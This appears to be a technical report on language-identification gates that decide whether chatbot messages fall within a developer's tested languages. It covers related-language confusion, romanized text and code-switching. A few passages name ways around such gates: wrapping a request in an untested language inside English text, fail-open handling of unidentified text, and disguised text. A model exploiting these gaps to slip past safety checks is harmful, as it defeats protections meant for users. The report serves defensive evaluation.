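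The researchers also trained identifiers that can return several labels. These score each language separately instead of dividing a total of one among the languages, so Danish and Bokmål can both score highly. They used a translation model to create the training data. If the model left a Danish sentence unchanged when asked to translate it into Bokmål, the researchers labeled the sentence as both. The best of these identifiers reached an exact-match accuracy of 96.4 percent.

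A gate with such an identifier could admit a message if any of its labels is in scope, so it wouldn't reject correct Danish that is also correct Norwegian. The best version takes about 38 milliseconds per sentence on an ordinary processor, which is slower than GlotLID's half a millisecond but still a short wait. Its more serious limitation is that it distinguishes only the Scandinavian languages and lumps all others together. Taking the second-highest label from an ordinary identifier isn't a good substitute, because the researchers found no consistent confidence threshold that made this work for the fastText-based programs.

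### What changed in OpenLID-v3

Sentences valid in two languages cause only some of the confusion, and much of it comes from missing labels and thin training data, which developers can fix. A manual check of the HPLT 3.0 dataset found that half of the text OpenLID-v2 had labeled Bosnian was Serbian in Latin letters. Serbian uses both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, but OpenLID-v2 had a label only for Serbian in Cyrillic.

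In OpenLID-v3, released in February 2026, Fedorova and colleagues added training text for Serbian in Latin letters and for more than a dozen other languages. They also added the "not-a-language" label and labels for Latin and for Francoprovençal, a language of the western Alps. They merged the labels of very similar varieties that OpenLID-v2 had often confused. Eight varieties of Arabic now share one label, two varieties of Persian share another, and the Bambara label also covers Dyula, a close relative. OpenLID-v3 has labels for 194 languages.

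OpenLID-v3 looks no better than OpenLID-v2 on general tests. Its average F1 score on FLORES+, the set of translated sentences used in the CommonLID study, was 97.7, against 98.1 for OpenLID-v2 and 98.4 for GlotLID. Such averages hide errors between related languages, so the researchers also tested three groups of related languages separately.

### Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian

Speakers of Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian mostly understand one another. One of the tests used sentences from parliamentary debates, labeled by the speaker's country. The table shows how a gate with only Croatian in its declared scope would handle 1,387 Croatian sentences and 1,213 in Bosnian or Serbian, based on the test results. The counts follow from the published precision and recall.

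| Identifier | Croatian sentences rejected | Bosnian or Serbian sentences admitted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLID-v2 | 274 | 313 |
| OpenLID-v3 | 289 | 157 |
| GlotLID | 132 | 294 |
| OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID agreeing | 316 | 129 |

OpenLID-v3 makes half as many false admissions as its predecessor, but a few more false rejections. It still admits 13 percent of the out-of-scope sentences, far more than one would expect from its FLORES+ score.

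Longer text doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In another test, each item combined many tweets by one user. OpenLID-v3 correctly labeled only 12 of the 22 Croatian users and 29 of the 94 Serbian users. GlotLID correctly labeled 17 of the Croatian users, but it also labeled 26 percent of the other users as Croatian, compared with 3 percent for OpenLID-v3. Pooling a user's messages, which helps with short texts in English, may therefore do little to distinguish these three languages.

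The researchers read samples of the mislabeled parliamentary sentences. About 20 percent had no clear sign of which language they were in, and a native speaker might not have done better. But another 22 percent had clear signs and no obvious source of confusion. The programs also made mistakes when a sentence contained one clue to the right language but several shared words that suggested another. "Milk", for example, is "mleko" in Serbian and "mlijeko" in Bosnian and Croatian. A human reader relies heavily on this spelling difference, but for the programs, words common to Serbian and Bosnian often outweighed it.

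Adding a second, specialized classifier for each group of related languages made no significant difference on two general tests. The researchers had trained these classifiers on the relevant part of OpenLID-v3's own data, and they concluded that better data would be more useful.

### Scandinavian languages

The Scandinavian results also depend on the test. OpenLID-v3 recognized 96.8 percent of the Bokmål sentences in FLORES+ but 87.0 percent of those in SLIDE. GlotLID recognized 99.4 and 90.5 percent. Part of the drop comes from sentences that are valid in two languages. If a sentence is valid in both Bokmål and Danish, a program that labels it Danish gets no credit for Bokmål.

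Test sets with one label per sentence can be badly wrong when a sentence is valid in more than one language. A native speaker rechecked 406 samples labeled Nynorsk in an existing test set and found that 163 of them, or 40 percent, were also valid Bokmål. Confusing the two matters little to a gate that accepts both forms of Norwegian, but confusing Norwegian with Danish matters if the gate accepts only one of them. On SLIDE, a Danish-only gate using OpenLID-v3 would reject about 16 percent of the Danish sentences and admit about 2 percent of the rest. Swedish is easier to distinguish, and a Swedish-only gate would reject about 3 percent of the Swedish sentences and admit about 1 percent of the rest.

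### Requiring two identifiers to agree

Operators may try to reduce errors by running two identifiers and accepting a label only when both return it. Fedorova and colleagues tried this with OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID. On 4,744 texts in Ligurian, Venetian and Friulian, three regional languages of northern Italy, the combination made labels more reliable but left more texts unlabelled.

| Identifier | Precision | Recall |
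|---|---|---|
| OpenLID-v3 | 96.5 | 74.2 |
| GlotLID | 97.6 | 75.2 |
| Both agreeing | 98.5 | 69.0 |

Most of the loss was in Venetian, which both programs often confuse with Italian. Requiring the two programs to agree removed 45 percent of the Venetian samples, while the numbers for Ligurian and Friulian barely changed.

The combination recognizes a text only if both programs do, so for any language its recall can't exceed that of the weaker program. In a set of web documents that included 110 in Latin-script Serbian, OpenLID-v3 recognized 55, GlotLID four, and the combination four. Low-resource languages lose the most recall because at least one of the programs is more likely to handle them badly.

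Checking each sentence with both programs improves precision less than it would if their errors were independent, because they tend to misclassify the same sentences. In the Croatian example, OpenLID-v3 wrongly admitted 157 sentences, and GlotLID wrongly admitted 24 percent of all out-of-scope sentences. If their errors were independent, about 38 sentences would have passed both checks, but 129 did.

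The researchers also report that the two programs never agreed on the Twitter users, which would make the combination useless there. Their other results contradict this. OpenLID-v3 correctly labeled 16 of the 21 Bosnian users and GlotLID correctly labeled 10, so both must have labeled at least five of the same users as Bosnian. The reported lack of agreement may come from an error in scoring the combination.

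Only the effect on languages in a gate's declared scope matters, so losing nearly half of the Venetian samples does no harm if Venetian is out of scope. On SLIDE, requiring agreement cut the false positive rate for Swedish from about 0.8 percent to 0.3 percent and left recall at 96.8 percent, the same as for OpenLID-v3 alone. That makes it a good choice for a Swedish-only gate, but it would more than double false rejections for a Croatian-only gate that had been using GlotLID.

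All of this assumes that the gate blocks a message when the identifiers disagree. LLM Guard admits text that its scanner can't identify. Under a rule like that, every disagreement would let a message through, so adding a second identifier would weaken the gate.

### What merged labels hide

Merging labels, as OpenLID-v3 does for Arabic, eliminates confusion between varieties because the system no longer distinguishes them. This works for a safety gate if the developer has safety evidence for every variety under the label. Otherwise, the gate admits untested varieties by design, and these admissions aren't counted as identification errors.

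A safety classifier can perform very differently on Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, which OpenLID-v3 gives the same label. In *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026), a test of safety classification in Arabic dialects, the classifier MARBERTv2 had an average F1 score of 92 on Egyptian Arabic and 69 on Moroccan Arabic when sorting text into detailed categories. If a developer had tested MARBERTv2 only on Egyptian text, the gate would not flag Moroccan text as untested. The large language models in the same study did better, giving unsafe answers to fewer than 5 percent of harmful prompts in dialect, so a weak classifier doesn't mean that every part of a system fails on Moroccan Arabic.

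An operator who needs the distinction can instead use an identifier with separate labels and add up the scores for only the in-scope labels, as with Akan and Twi.

### Is the confusion harmless?

A gate that confuses Galician with Portuguese does no damage if a safeguard tested in Portuguese works just as well in Galician. That depends on the safeguard rather than the identifier. The similarity that makes the two languages hard for a program to tell apart may also make the safeguard work equally well in both, but the evidence for this is mixed.

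In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) trained a safety classifier on 13 languages, including Spanish but not Portuguese or Galician. Its F1 score, averaged over six tests of harmful content, was 85.6 in Spanish, 85.3 in Portuguese and 86.1 in Galician, so mistaking one of these languages for another would hardly matter for this classifier. However, the tests were machine-translated from English, as was the Spanish training text, and real Galician messages may resemble that text less than the translated tests do. The researchers also work at a company that sells such safeguards.

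Language models give less consistent results. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested 1,400 machine-generated harmful requests in each of 12 European languages. They also took versions of Meta's Llama models whose safety training other developers had removed, and used examples in selected languages to retrain them to refuse harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer.

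| Model | Czech | Slovak |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, as released | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Llama 70B, retrained in English only | 3.2 | 13.5 |
| Llama 8B, retrained in Czech only | 1.2 | 6.1 |
| gpt-oss-20B, as released | 1.5 | 1.5 |

For the two released models, a test in Czech would have predicted the Slovak result almost exactly. For the Llama 70B model retrained in English, the same test would have predicted about 45 harmful answers to the 1,400 Slovak requests, but the model gave about 190. Only the training of the model had changed between the two cases.

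The researchers conclude that safety training carries over better between related languages, and the Czech-trained model's results fit that pattern. It gave harmful answers to 6.1 percent of requests in Slovak and 18.8 percent in Latvian. The Slovak rate was still five times the Czech rate. A smaller language does not always have weaker protection than a larger related one. Mistral Nemo, another open model, gave harmful answers to 35.7 percent of requests in Spanish and 15.5 percent in Portuguese.

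A filter's catch rate can differ even within what most people would call one language. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, ran OpenAI's moderation filter on harmful requests for images. It caught 31.9 percent in standard German but only 24.1 percent in Bavarian, and 27.7 percent in standard Arabic but 25.2 percent in Egyptian Arabic. This was a small part of their study, with one filter and machine-translated prompts, but the lower rates in Bavarian and Egyptian Arabic matter for a gate. If an identifier labels Bavarian text as German, the gate admits it based on tests in standard German, which overstate how much the filter will catch.

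Confusing two languages is therefore harmless for a particular system if its safeguards work about equally well in both. A developer can find this out only by testing both languages, and has to repeat the comparison after every significant change to the model or its filters, since retraining alone was enough to separate Czech from Slovak. Once the results in Slovak are good, the developer has no reason to exclude it from the declared scope. The gate can then accept both languages, so it no longer matters which label "Je to obrovský problém" gets.

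## Romanized text: South Asian languages and transliterated Cyrillic

Hindi and Urdu speakers can largely understand one another, but language identifiers seldom confuse the two languages when they are written in their usual scripts. Hindi uses Devanagari, and Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script. The scripts share no letters, so a single letter can be enough to tell the languages apart.

People also type both languages in Latin letters, which removes this cue. Benton, Gutkin and colleagues point out in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) that the two languages then share many letter sequences as well as an alphabet. For example, people write the word for "complete" as "sampoorn", "samporan", "sampuran" or "sumpoorn" in both. The identifier also has to distinguish the text from English and every other Latin-script language on its list.

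### How people write in Latin letters

Romanization, or writing a language in Latin letters instead of its usual script, is common in South Asia. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) found that 83 percent of Hindi messages and 73 percent of Telugu messages sent to an Indian maternal health organization on WhatsApp were romanized. The shares may differ on other services, but a test using only Devanagari would cover less than a fifth of this organization's Hindi messages.

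A romanized message is in its original language but written in Latin letters. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "aap kaise hain" ("how are you?"), whose words and grammar are entirely Hindi.

Most of these languages have no standard spelling in Latin letters. A word list that Benton and colleagues used averages 2.8 romanized spellings per word across 11 languages. If each word had three equally common spellings and an identifier's training text contained only one of them, the chance that every word in a user's five-word message matched the training text would be (1/3)⁵, or about 0.4 percent. The problem is less severe for programs that use short runs of letters, because different spellings of a word can share them, as "sampoorn" and "sampuran" share "samp".

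Some users also write sounds as digits. *Language Identification for Social Media* (Cardoso and Roy, 2016) reports that people write the Arabic letter ayn as "ai", "ay", or "3" because the digit resembles the letter. It also gives the example "la7ma", meaning "meat". An identifier that deletes digits before reading a text, as CLD2 does, would lose part of that word.

### A tested language in an untested script

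Multilingual tests of AI systems mostly use each language's usual script, so a developer with safety evidence for Hindi may have none for romanized Hindi. Khullar and colleagues tested whether romanization affects performance by having language models sort 3,153 health messages into emergencies, non-emergencies and messages with too little information. The stronger models' F1 scores averaged 1 to 8 points lower for romanized messages than for messages in the usual scripts.

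Romanization mostly made the models less decisive. The four best models classified 25.2 percent of romanized non-emergencies as lacking enough information, compared with 12.8 percent of those in the usual scripts. But they misclassified fewer emergencies as non-emergencies when the messages were romanized, 15.3 percent instead of 21.2 percent.

People who romanize might also write about different problems. To control for this, the researchers had GPT-4o translate 453 health prompts into both the native script and the romanized form of each language. Scores were still 5.4 points lower on average for the romanized versions. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better, but a developer can't assume that results in Devanagari also hold for romanized Hindi.

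A declared scope should therefore list each language with its script. Similarly, AWS lists Hindi in Latin letters separately for its banned-topics check. The table shows how a gate would handle a romanized Hindi message under three scopes.

| Label the message gets | Only English in scope | Only Hindi in Devanagari in scope | Hindi in both scripts in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | False admission | Correct rejection | False rejection |
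| **Hindi** | Correct rejection | False admission, unless the gate also checks the script | Correct admission |
| **Urdu** | Correct rejection | Correct rejection | False rejection |

### Cyrillic languages in Latin letters

CHALIS, the test set with the shared Czech and Slovak sentences, also contains text in scripts unusual for its language. Tichý and Libovický used a program to convert Wikipedia sentences in Russian, Bulgarian, Macedonian, Serbian and Ukrainian from Cyrillic to Latin letters. They also converted Kazakh from Cyrillic to the Arabic script, which Kazakh speakers used before the Soviet period.

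The identifiers had recognized the original sentences almost perfectly. After conversion to Latin letters, fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID had F1 scores of 0 in every language reported. CLD3 scored 76 percent for Russian and 68 percent for Bulgarian but failed on Macedonian and Serbian. All four identifiers scored 0 on Kazakh in Arabic script.

The label sets explain much of this. Google's list of CLD3 labels includes Russian and Bulgarian in Latin letters, but Macedonian, Serbian and Kazakh only in Cyrillic. GlotLID and OpenLID also have labels that combine a language with a script (Kargaran and colleagues; Burchell, *open-lid-dataset*). If a program's only label for Russian is "Russian in Cyrillic", it has no correct label for romanized Russian.

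An F1 score of zero means that the program never gave the correct label. If a developer had tested a system in romanized Russian and included it in the declared scope, a gate using any of the three programs would have rejected all of these sentences. As with Kikuyu, an English-only gate would have admitted any sentences that the program mislabeled as English. Tichý and Libovický published only F1 scores for this part of the test, and their dataset contains the sentences and correct labels but not the programs' output, so an operator would have to run the programs to find out how many were mislabeled this way.

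The wrong labels were probably for languages in the same script as the text, since nearly all of ConLID's errors were. If so, romanized Russian could have received any of dozens of labels, including English. CLD3 has only five labels for languages in Arabic script (Arabic, Persian, Pashto, Sindhi and Urdu), so it probably gave the Kazakh sentences one of those, and a gate with Arabic in its declared scope might have admitted many of them. Serbian in Latin letters looks much like Croatian, so a gate that accepts Croatian might admit it.

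Machine-romanized text is also more regular than what people type, because the conversion program follows fixed rules. Bulgarians use several different Latin spellings online, according to *Evaluation of Off-the-Shelf Language Identification Tools on Bulgarian Social Media Posts* (Gargova, Temnikova and colleagues, 2022). Gargova and colleagues tested seven identifiers and found that only CLD3 could recognize Bulgarian in Latin letters, but they didn't measure how often it did so.

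Cardoso and Roy used real romanized messages in 2016. They retrained langid.py on social media text and gave romanized Russian its own label. The program recognized 88 percent of romanized Russian in comments and 79 percent in posts on Twitter and similar sites. These figures may be too high because the researchers found the messages by searching for common romanized words, which would miss messages with unusual spellings.

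The new label also lowered accuracy for Russian in Cyrillic, from 99.2 to 93.8 percent on Twitter and similar sites, partly because many messages contained both scripts. Treating the two forms as one language raised accuracy to 99.1 percent, but a gate that did this wouldn't show whether a message was in the script the developer had tested.

### Bhasha-Abhijnaanam

Madhani, Khapra and Kunchukuttan (2023) released Bhasha-Abhijnaanam, a language identification test set, and IndicLID, an identifier, both for the 22 languages listed in India's constitution.

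The sentences for 11 of the languages came from an existing collection of Wikipedia sentences that people had retyped in Latin letters. About 7 percent of these were removed, mainly names and English loanwords that didn't clearly belong to one language. For the other languages, annotators were asked to romanize sentences in whatever way felt natural.

IndicLID's developers had almost no romanized text for training, so they used a transliteration program to convert up to 100,000 sentences per language from the usual script into Latin letters. IndicLID first checks whether more than half of a text's characters are Latin. If so, it uses a fast classifier trained on the converted sentences, and passes the text to a slower transformer if that classifier's score is 0.6 or lower.

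IndicLID correctly labeled about 98.6 percent of the sentences in their usual scripts but only 80.4 percent of the romanized ones. The fast classifier alone correctly labeled 71.5 percent of the romanized sentences.

The researchers then replaced the human spellings in the romanized test with spellings from the transliteration program they had used for training. Accuracy on the same sentences rose to 96.0 percent. A developer who tested the identifier only on machine-romanized text would therefore expect it to mislabel about 4 percent of messages, when it actually mislabeled about 20 percent of those spelled by humans.

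IndicLID recognized 97 percent of the romanized Kannada sentences and 93 percent of the Tamil ones, but only 53 percent of the Hindi and 46 percent of the Urdu. A gate set to admit only romanized Hindi would have rejected about 2,150 of the 4,606 Hindi sentences and admitted about 730 of the roughly 51,000 sentences in the other languages.

Some of the confusion may have come from the training text. The transliteration program was trained on a lot of Hindi, so its transliterations of Nepali, Marathi, Konkani and Sanskrit may have looked too much like Hindi. An identifier trained on them could mistake real Hindi for one of those languages.

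### Training on varied spellings

Benton and colleagues at Google noticed that the transliteration program had always spelled a given word the same way. They trained a simpler program on the word list with several human spellings per word. For each word, it found the eight most likely spellings and drew one at random, with probabilities based on their scores. The same word could appear as "pichle" in one sentence and "pichhale" in another, and each pass over the training text produced a new version.

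They compared training sets on 11,000 human-romanized sentences, 1,000 in each of 11 languages. The table shows the percentage of sentences that fastText and mT5-large, a much larger transformer-based classifier, each labeled correctly.

| Training text | fastText | mT5-large |
|---|---|---|
| Madhani and colleagues' original | 82.2 | 85.5 |
| New program, most likely spelling only | 81.3 | 82.2 |
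| New program, spelling drawn at random | 88.2 | 87.4 |
| Ten random versions plus the original | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| The same, plus romanized text from the web | 90.5 | 89.6 |

The second and third rows use the same transliteration program and source sentences, so fastText's 7-point gain came from varying the spelling. With varied spellings, the small classifier also outperformed the large one.

A fastText model trained only on machine-romanized text reached 90.5 percent accuracy and an F1 score of 85.4 on the Bhasha-Abhijnaanam test, compared with 80.4 percent and 74.7 for IndicLID. Adding romanized web text to the training data raised accuracy to 92.2 percent and F1 to 88.2, with 60 percent fewer wrong labels than IndicLID.

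The results on the 11,000 sentences also show how much the varied spellings would help a gate whose declared scope includes only one romanized language. The counts below are calculated from fastText's precision and recall before and after it was trained on the new machine-made text, without the web text.

| Language in scope | In-scope sentences rejected, out of 1,000 | Other sentences admitted, out of 10,000 |
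|---|---|---|
| **Hindi, before** | 401 | 231 |
| **Hindi, after** | 143 | 198 |
| **Urdu, before** | 572 | 93 |
| **Urdu, after** | 354 | 93 |

The Hindi gate would wrongly reject far fewer sentences and wrongly admit slightly fewer. The Urdu gate would still reject more than a third of the Urdu sentences. Some of these are probably also valid Hindi, like the sentences that are valid in both Czech and Slovak.

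Short messages also remained difficult. The sentences that fastText mislabeled both before and after the change had a median length of 20 characters, compared with 90 for those it labeled correctly both times. Many of the errors involved names or English words, which Madhani and colleagues had largely removed from their test, but a gate would still receive messages containing them.

### Romanized Hindi and English

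These results apply to languages for which someone has prepared the necessary data. Benton and colleagues needed text in the usual script, a list of romanized spellings written by people, and a human-romanized test set. They covered 20 South Asian languages and suggested Arabic, Amharic and Tigrinya as future work. An operator whose users romanize one of those three languages can't assume the same improvement.

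The test also contains only South Asian languages, so it doesn't measure how often romanized Hindi is mislabeled as English and passes an English-only gate. A developer would need one identifier with labels for both English and romanized languages, and would need to test it on real messages in all of them, including messages that mix Hindi with English.

Adding labels for romanized languages can also make a gate reject English by mistake. The romanized web text in the table came from GlotCC, a collection of pages that GlotLID had labeled with high confidence. Benton and colleagues found English among its romanized sentences. "Happy Holi quotes and status", about the Hindu spring festival, was labeled Gujarati, and a sentence about the actress Ayeza Khan was labeled Sindhi. An English-only gate that relied on these labels would reject both.

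These examples don't show how common the error is, but English messages with many South Asian names or terms could be especially likely to cause it. As with African-American English, an operator should measure false rejections on such messages before adding romanized labels.

The web text was useful for training despite these mistakes. Adding romanized text from another collection, MADLAD-400, to the original training set generally lowered accuracy. More romanized text therefore doesn't guarantee a better identifier, particularly if another identifier assigned the labels.

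### Checking the script separately

A gate can also check the script without identifying the language. *GlotScript* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2023) describes a program that looks up each character's script in Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character. The program covers 161 scripts and returns the share of a text in each one. It takes about 0.08 milliseconds for a sentence of 100 characters. It puts punctuation and symbols, which many scripts share, in a separate category.

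Checking the script is much more accurate than identifying the language because it mostly involves looking up characters. A gate can require both the Hindi label and Devanagari script, which prevents the false admission in the middle column of the first table. An English-only gate can likewise reject any message written mostly in another script, whatever label the identifier returns.

A script check can't distinguish "aap kaise hain" from "how are you", because both are entirely in Latin letters. It therefore can't catch the error when a language identifier labels romanized Hindi as English. People can also disguise text to mislead automatic checks, so an operator can't rely on tests of ordinary romanization alone.

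GlotScript also lists the scripts used for more than 7,000 languages. Its main entry for Persian omits Latin, because including it would make the list less useful for removing wrongly labeled text from Persian datasets. GlotScript acknowledges that Persian speakers abroad may text in Latin letters. A developer who has tested a system in romanized Persian would need to change the list before using it in a gate, or the gate would reject those users' messages.

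A script check can also help with the model's answers, but here too it can't tell romanized text from English. Sharma and colleagues asked four models to rewrite 142 English questions and answers in romanized Telugu. Gemini 2.5 Flash included Telugu script in 24 of the answers, which a script check would catch. Qwen3.5-35B returned 16 answers in the original English, and a script check would pass all of them because they are in Latin script.

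## Code-switching: messages in two languages at once

A romanized message may still be in a single language. Many bilingual people also use two languages in the same message, which linguists call code-switching. Suppose a user writes this to a chatbot:

"Good morning! My grandmother turns eighty tomorrow and I want to surprise her at breakfast. Escríbele un poema corto sobre el mar."

The last sentence means "Write her a short poem about the sea." An identifier that returns one label should choose English, since 15 of the 22 words are English, but the instruction is in the other seven. An English-only gate would admit the message, and the model would act on an instruction in a language the developer hasn't tested.

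*MaskLID* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024) cites an earlier estimate that about 3.5 percent of tweets mix languages. The share is probably higher on a service for bilingual users.

### From one label to several

When people mix languages, each word needs its own language label, as Çetinoğlu, Schulz and Vu (2016) explain in *Challenges of Computational Processing of Code-Switching*. But a word doesn't always belong to one language. Annotators of Turkish-German text disagreed about whether "leggings" was English or German, and some writers added the Turkish plural ending to a German noun to make "Aufgabeler" ("assignments").

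Most early word-by-word programs had to know in advance which two languages to expect. Burchell, Birch and colleagues (2024), in *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think*, tried to remove this requirement by giving each sentence a set of labels, chosen from about 200 languages or more. They compared three programs:

- OpenLID returned every label with a score above 0.3. Since its scores add up to one, it could return at most three.
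- MultiLID, a new program, scored each language separately. It always returned the best label and added a second if that score was far above the average. It learned from the same single-language text as OpenLID, because mixed text is scarce.
- Franc returned its best label and added the second if it scored above 0.99.

The table shows how often each program returned exactly the right set of labels for mixed sentences, in percent.

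| Languages | MultiLID | OpenLID | Franc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian and English | 15.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Standard and Egyptian Arabic | 9.9 | 3.7 | 0 |
| Turkish and English | 6.2 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Chinese and English | 3.7 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Basque and Spanish | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Spanish and English | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

OpenLID correctly identified 92.6 percent of single-language sentences. It scored 41.7 percent on the whole Spanish-English set, which is much higher than 0.6 percent only because about two thirds of those tweets were in one language.

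OpenLID usually found one language and missed the other. In the Turkish-English set, it detected Turkish in 95 percent of the sentences that contained it and English in only 3 percent. It returned no label for 12 percent of the mixed Spanish-English tweets. A gate that fails open, as LLM Guard does, would admit all of those unlabeled tweets.

Burchell and colleagues give several reasons for the poor results. OpenLID's design favors a single label, while MultiLID adds incorrect labels. On the Spanish-English tweets, it predicted 126 languages. The programs also rely on short runs of letters, which informal spelling disrupts, and they were trained mostly on formal text.

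The correct label can also be unclear. One tweet reads "hoy me siento bien senior" ("today I feel good" plus "senior"). Annotators can disagree about whether a single word like "senior" is a switch into English or a borrowing that is now part of Spanish.

### Why the second-best label is often wrong

It might seem that the identifier's second choice should be the message's second language. More often it is a relative of the first. In fastText-based programs such as OpenLID, the raw score of a text is the average of the raw scores of its words. Suppose a message has seven Turkish words and three English ones, with these invented scores:

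| | Turkish | Azerbaijani | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Turkish word | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Each English word | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Average over the ten words | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Final score after softmax | 75% | 18% | 7% |

Azerbaijani ranks second because it resembles Turkish, although the message contains no Azerbaijani. A threshold of 0.3 would return only Turkish. Lowering it to 0.1 would add Azerbaijani but still miss English.

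Kargaran and colleagues examined a real message, a Turkish sentence that ends with the English phrase "falling in love at a coffee shop". OpenLID ranked Turkish first, Azerbaijani second and English fifteenth.

### How MaskLID finds the second language

MaskLID adds a procedure to an existing identifier and needs no training of its own. It works in three steps:

1. Identify the main language of the whole text.
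2. Mask (hide) every word for which that language is among the three highest-scoring ones.
3. Identify the language of the words that remain.

In the invented example, masking the seven Turkish words would raise the final score for English from 7 to 99.5 percent. In the coffee shop sentence, masking raised English from fifteenth place to first, with a score of 0.9999.

The second step uses the top three languages because some words look slightly more like a related language than their own. A German sentence may contain words that score highest for Dutch and second for German. If MaskLID left those words unmasked, it might report Dutch as a second language.

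MaskLID stops when the remaining text is 20 bytes or shorter (about 20 letters) or after a maximum number of rounds, which was two in the tests. It also requires the words that support a language to be long enough in total and to score at least 0.9 for that language on their own.

For the birthday message, the first round should return English and mask the English words. The remaining Spanish is about 38 bytes long, so a second round can identify it. If the Spanish part had been only "escríbele un poema" ("write her a poem"), which is 19 bytes long, MaskLID would have stopped after finding English.

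The table shows the number of mixed sentences for which GlotLID returned exactly the right two languages.

| Languages | Sentences | GlotLID alone | GlotLID with MaskLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish and English | 333 | 4 | 91 |
| Basque and Spanish | 440 | 9 | 43 |
| Hindi and English | 253 | 5 | 29 |
| Nepali and English | 712 | 0 | 22 |

This is a large improvement, but even in the best case MaskLID missed 73 percent of the mixtures. Most of those it missed contained short insertions. In the Turkish-English sentences that the program labeled only Turkish, the English part averaged 18 bytes, compared with 42 in the sentences it labeled correctly.

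MaskLID also detected second languages in sentences that had only one. Without it, GlotLID labeled 486 of 508 entirely English sentences as only English, and adding MaskLID reduced this to 459. Increasing the minimum length from 20 to 25 bytes raised this count to 473 but reduced the number of correctly labeled Turkish-English sentences from 91 to 67.

### Newer methods

*Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (Radoła, Crego and Yvon, 2026) traces many of MaskLID's errors to its word scores. GlotLID gave the correct language an average score of 0.98 for whole sentences but only 0.31 for single words. It labeled "i the same lady how u doing" as Norwegian. The researchers trained a new identifier on single words as well as sentences, and MaskLID's exact matches rose from 30 to 39 percent on mixed text and from 76 to 94 percent on single-language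 text.

They then replaced the successive rounds with a method that assigns languages to all the words at once. It searches for the assignment with the highest total score and can subtract a penalty for each language used, so higher penalties lead to fewer languages. This raised exact matches on mixed text to between 42 and 67 percent, depending on the settings. It is slower, taking roughly 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per sentence on a desktop computer.

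The most accurate results come from a model trained to label each word in context. In *MixLID*, Hong, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on 123 million single-language examples, then on about 634,000 mixed-language ones. The model covers 111 combinations of language and script. On two Spanish-English test sets, it labeled 96.1 and 92.8 percent of the words correctly, compared with 22.9 and 25.8 percent for MaskLID. The second result is more reliable because some of the training text came from the same collection as the first test set.

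MaskLID's scores depend heavily on the language identifier it uses. Radoła and colleagues found that MaskLID recovered 75 percent of the words in Spanish-English text when it used their own identifier. MixLID's researchers tested it on only a few language pairs, nearly all including English, so its accuracy on pairs such as Swahili and English is unknown.

Large language models can also label the language of each word in mixed text. Yang and Chai (2025) found in *CodeMixBench* that GPT-4o correctly labeled 88.3 percent of the words in Spanish-English text and averaged 83.1 percent over ten language pairs. The prompt named the two languages, which a gate wouldn't know in advance. In *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), GPT-4o had an F1 score of 92.7 for labeling words in Hindi-English text and 98.1 for identifying the main language. Newer models may do better.

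A classifier can have high overall word accuracy and still perform poorly on one of the languages. A classifier in *EnTaCs* (2026) labeled 93.3 percent of the words in English-Tamil messages correctly, but its F1 score was only 63.8 for romanized Tamil, which an English-only gate must recognize.

### Three rules for a gate

Once an identifier can return several languages, an operator has to decide what the gate does with them. There are three obvious rules:

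- **Main language:** admit the message if its main language is in scope.
- **Every language:** admit the message only if every detected language is in scope.
- **Each segment:** divide the message and check each part separately.

For each rule, the table shows how an English-only gate would handle the birthday message and an ordinary English message in which the identifier wrongly detects some Dutch.

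| Rule | Birthday message, Spanish detected | Birthday message, Spanish missed | English message, Dutch wrongly detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main language** | False admission | False admission | Correct admission |
| **Every language** | Correct rejection | False admission | False rejection |
| **Each segment** | Admits the English and stops the Spanish | False admission | Stops part of the message |

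**Main language.** A rule based on the message's main language admits the Spanish instruction even if the identifier makes no mistakes. An attacker could exploit it by surrounding a request in an untested language with enough English. The rule suits other purposes, such as testing whether chatbots answer in the expected language. *OLA* (2026) does this by labeling each sentence of an answer and taking the majority, so that a few foreign terms don't count as an error. The same method would label the birthday message as English.

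A gate that admits a message only if every detected language is allowed works only as well as the identifier detects second languages. The results from Radoła and colleagues allow a rough estimate of its errors. Suppose an English-only gate receives 9,000 messages in English and 1,000 that mix English and Spanish, and the average exact-match rates apply to both groups. The gate falsely rejects an English message whenever the identifier returns anything other than English alone. It falsely admits a mixed message only if the identifier returns English alone, so the share of mixed messages without an exact match is an upper limit on false admissions.

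| Method | English messages rejected, out of 9,000 | Mixed messages admitted, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| MaskLID with the new identifier | 540 | Up to 610 |
| New method, set for single-language text | 360 | Up to 580 |
| New method, balanced | 1,080 | Up to 460 |
| New method, set for mixed text | 8,640 | Up to 330 |

The last setting has no penalty for extra languages, so it reports two for almost every text. It often labels English-only text as English and Dutch, or English and French. That does no harm when the operator already knows a text contains two languages, but it would make a gate useless.

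Borrowed words cause further false rejections. Few operators would want the gate to reject "My abuela turns eighty tomorrow" over one Spanish word. *Loanword or Switch?* (2026) examined Kazakh social media posts, in which Russian borrowings are common. A keyword search flagged 27,628 posts as mixed, but a manual check confirmed only 460 real switches. If the gate ignored second-language text shorter than 20 bytes, it would let "abuela" through, but it would also let through the request "escríbele un poema" ("write her a poem").

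The rule an operator needs also depends on what a set of labels means. With the multi-label identifiers for Scandinavian languages, two labels mean that the sentence is valid in either language, so one in-scope label is enough. For the birthday message, "English" and "Spanish" would mean that it contains both languages, so both must be in scope.

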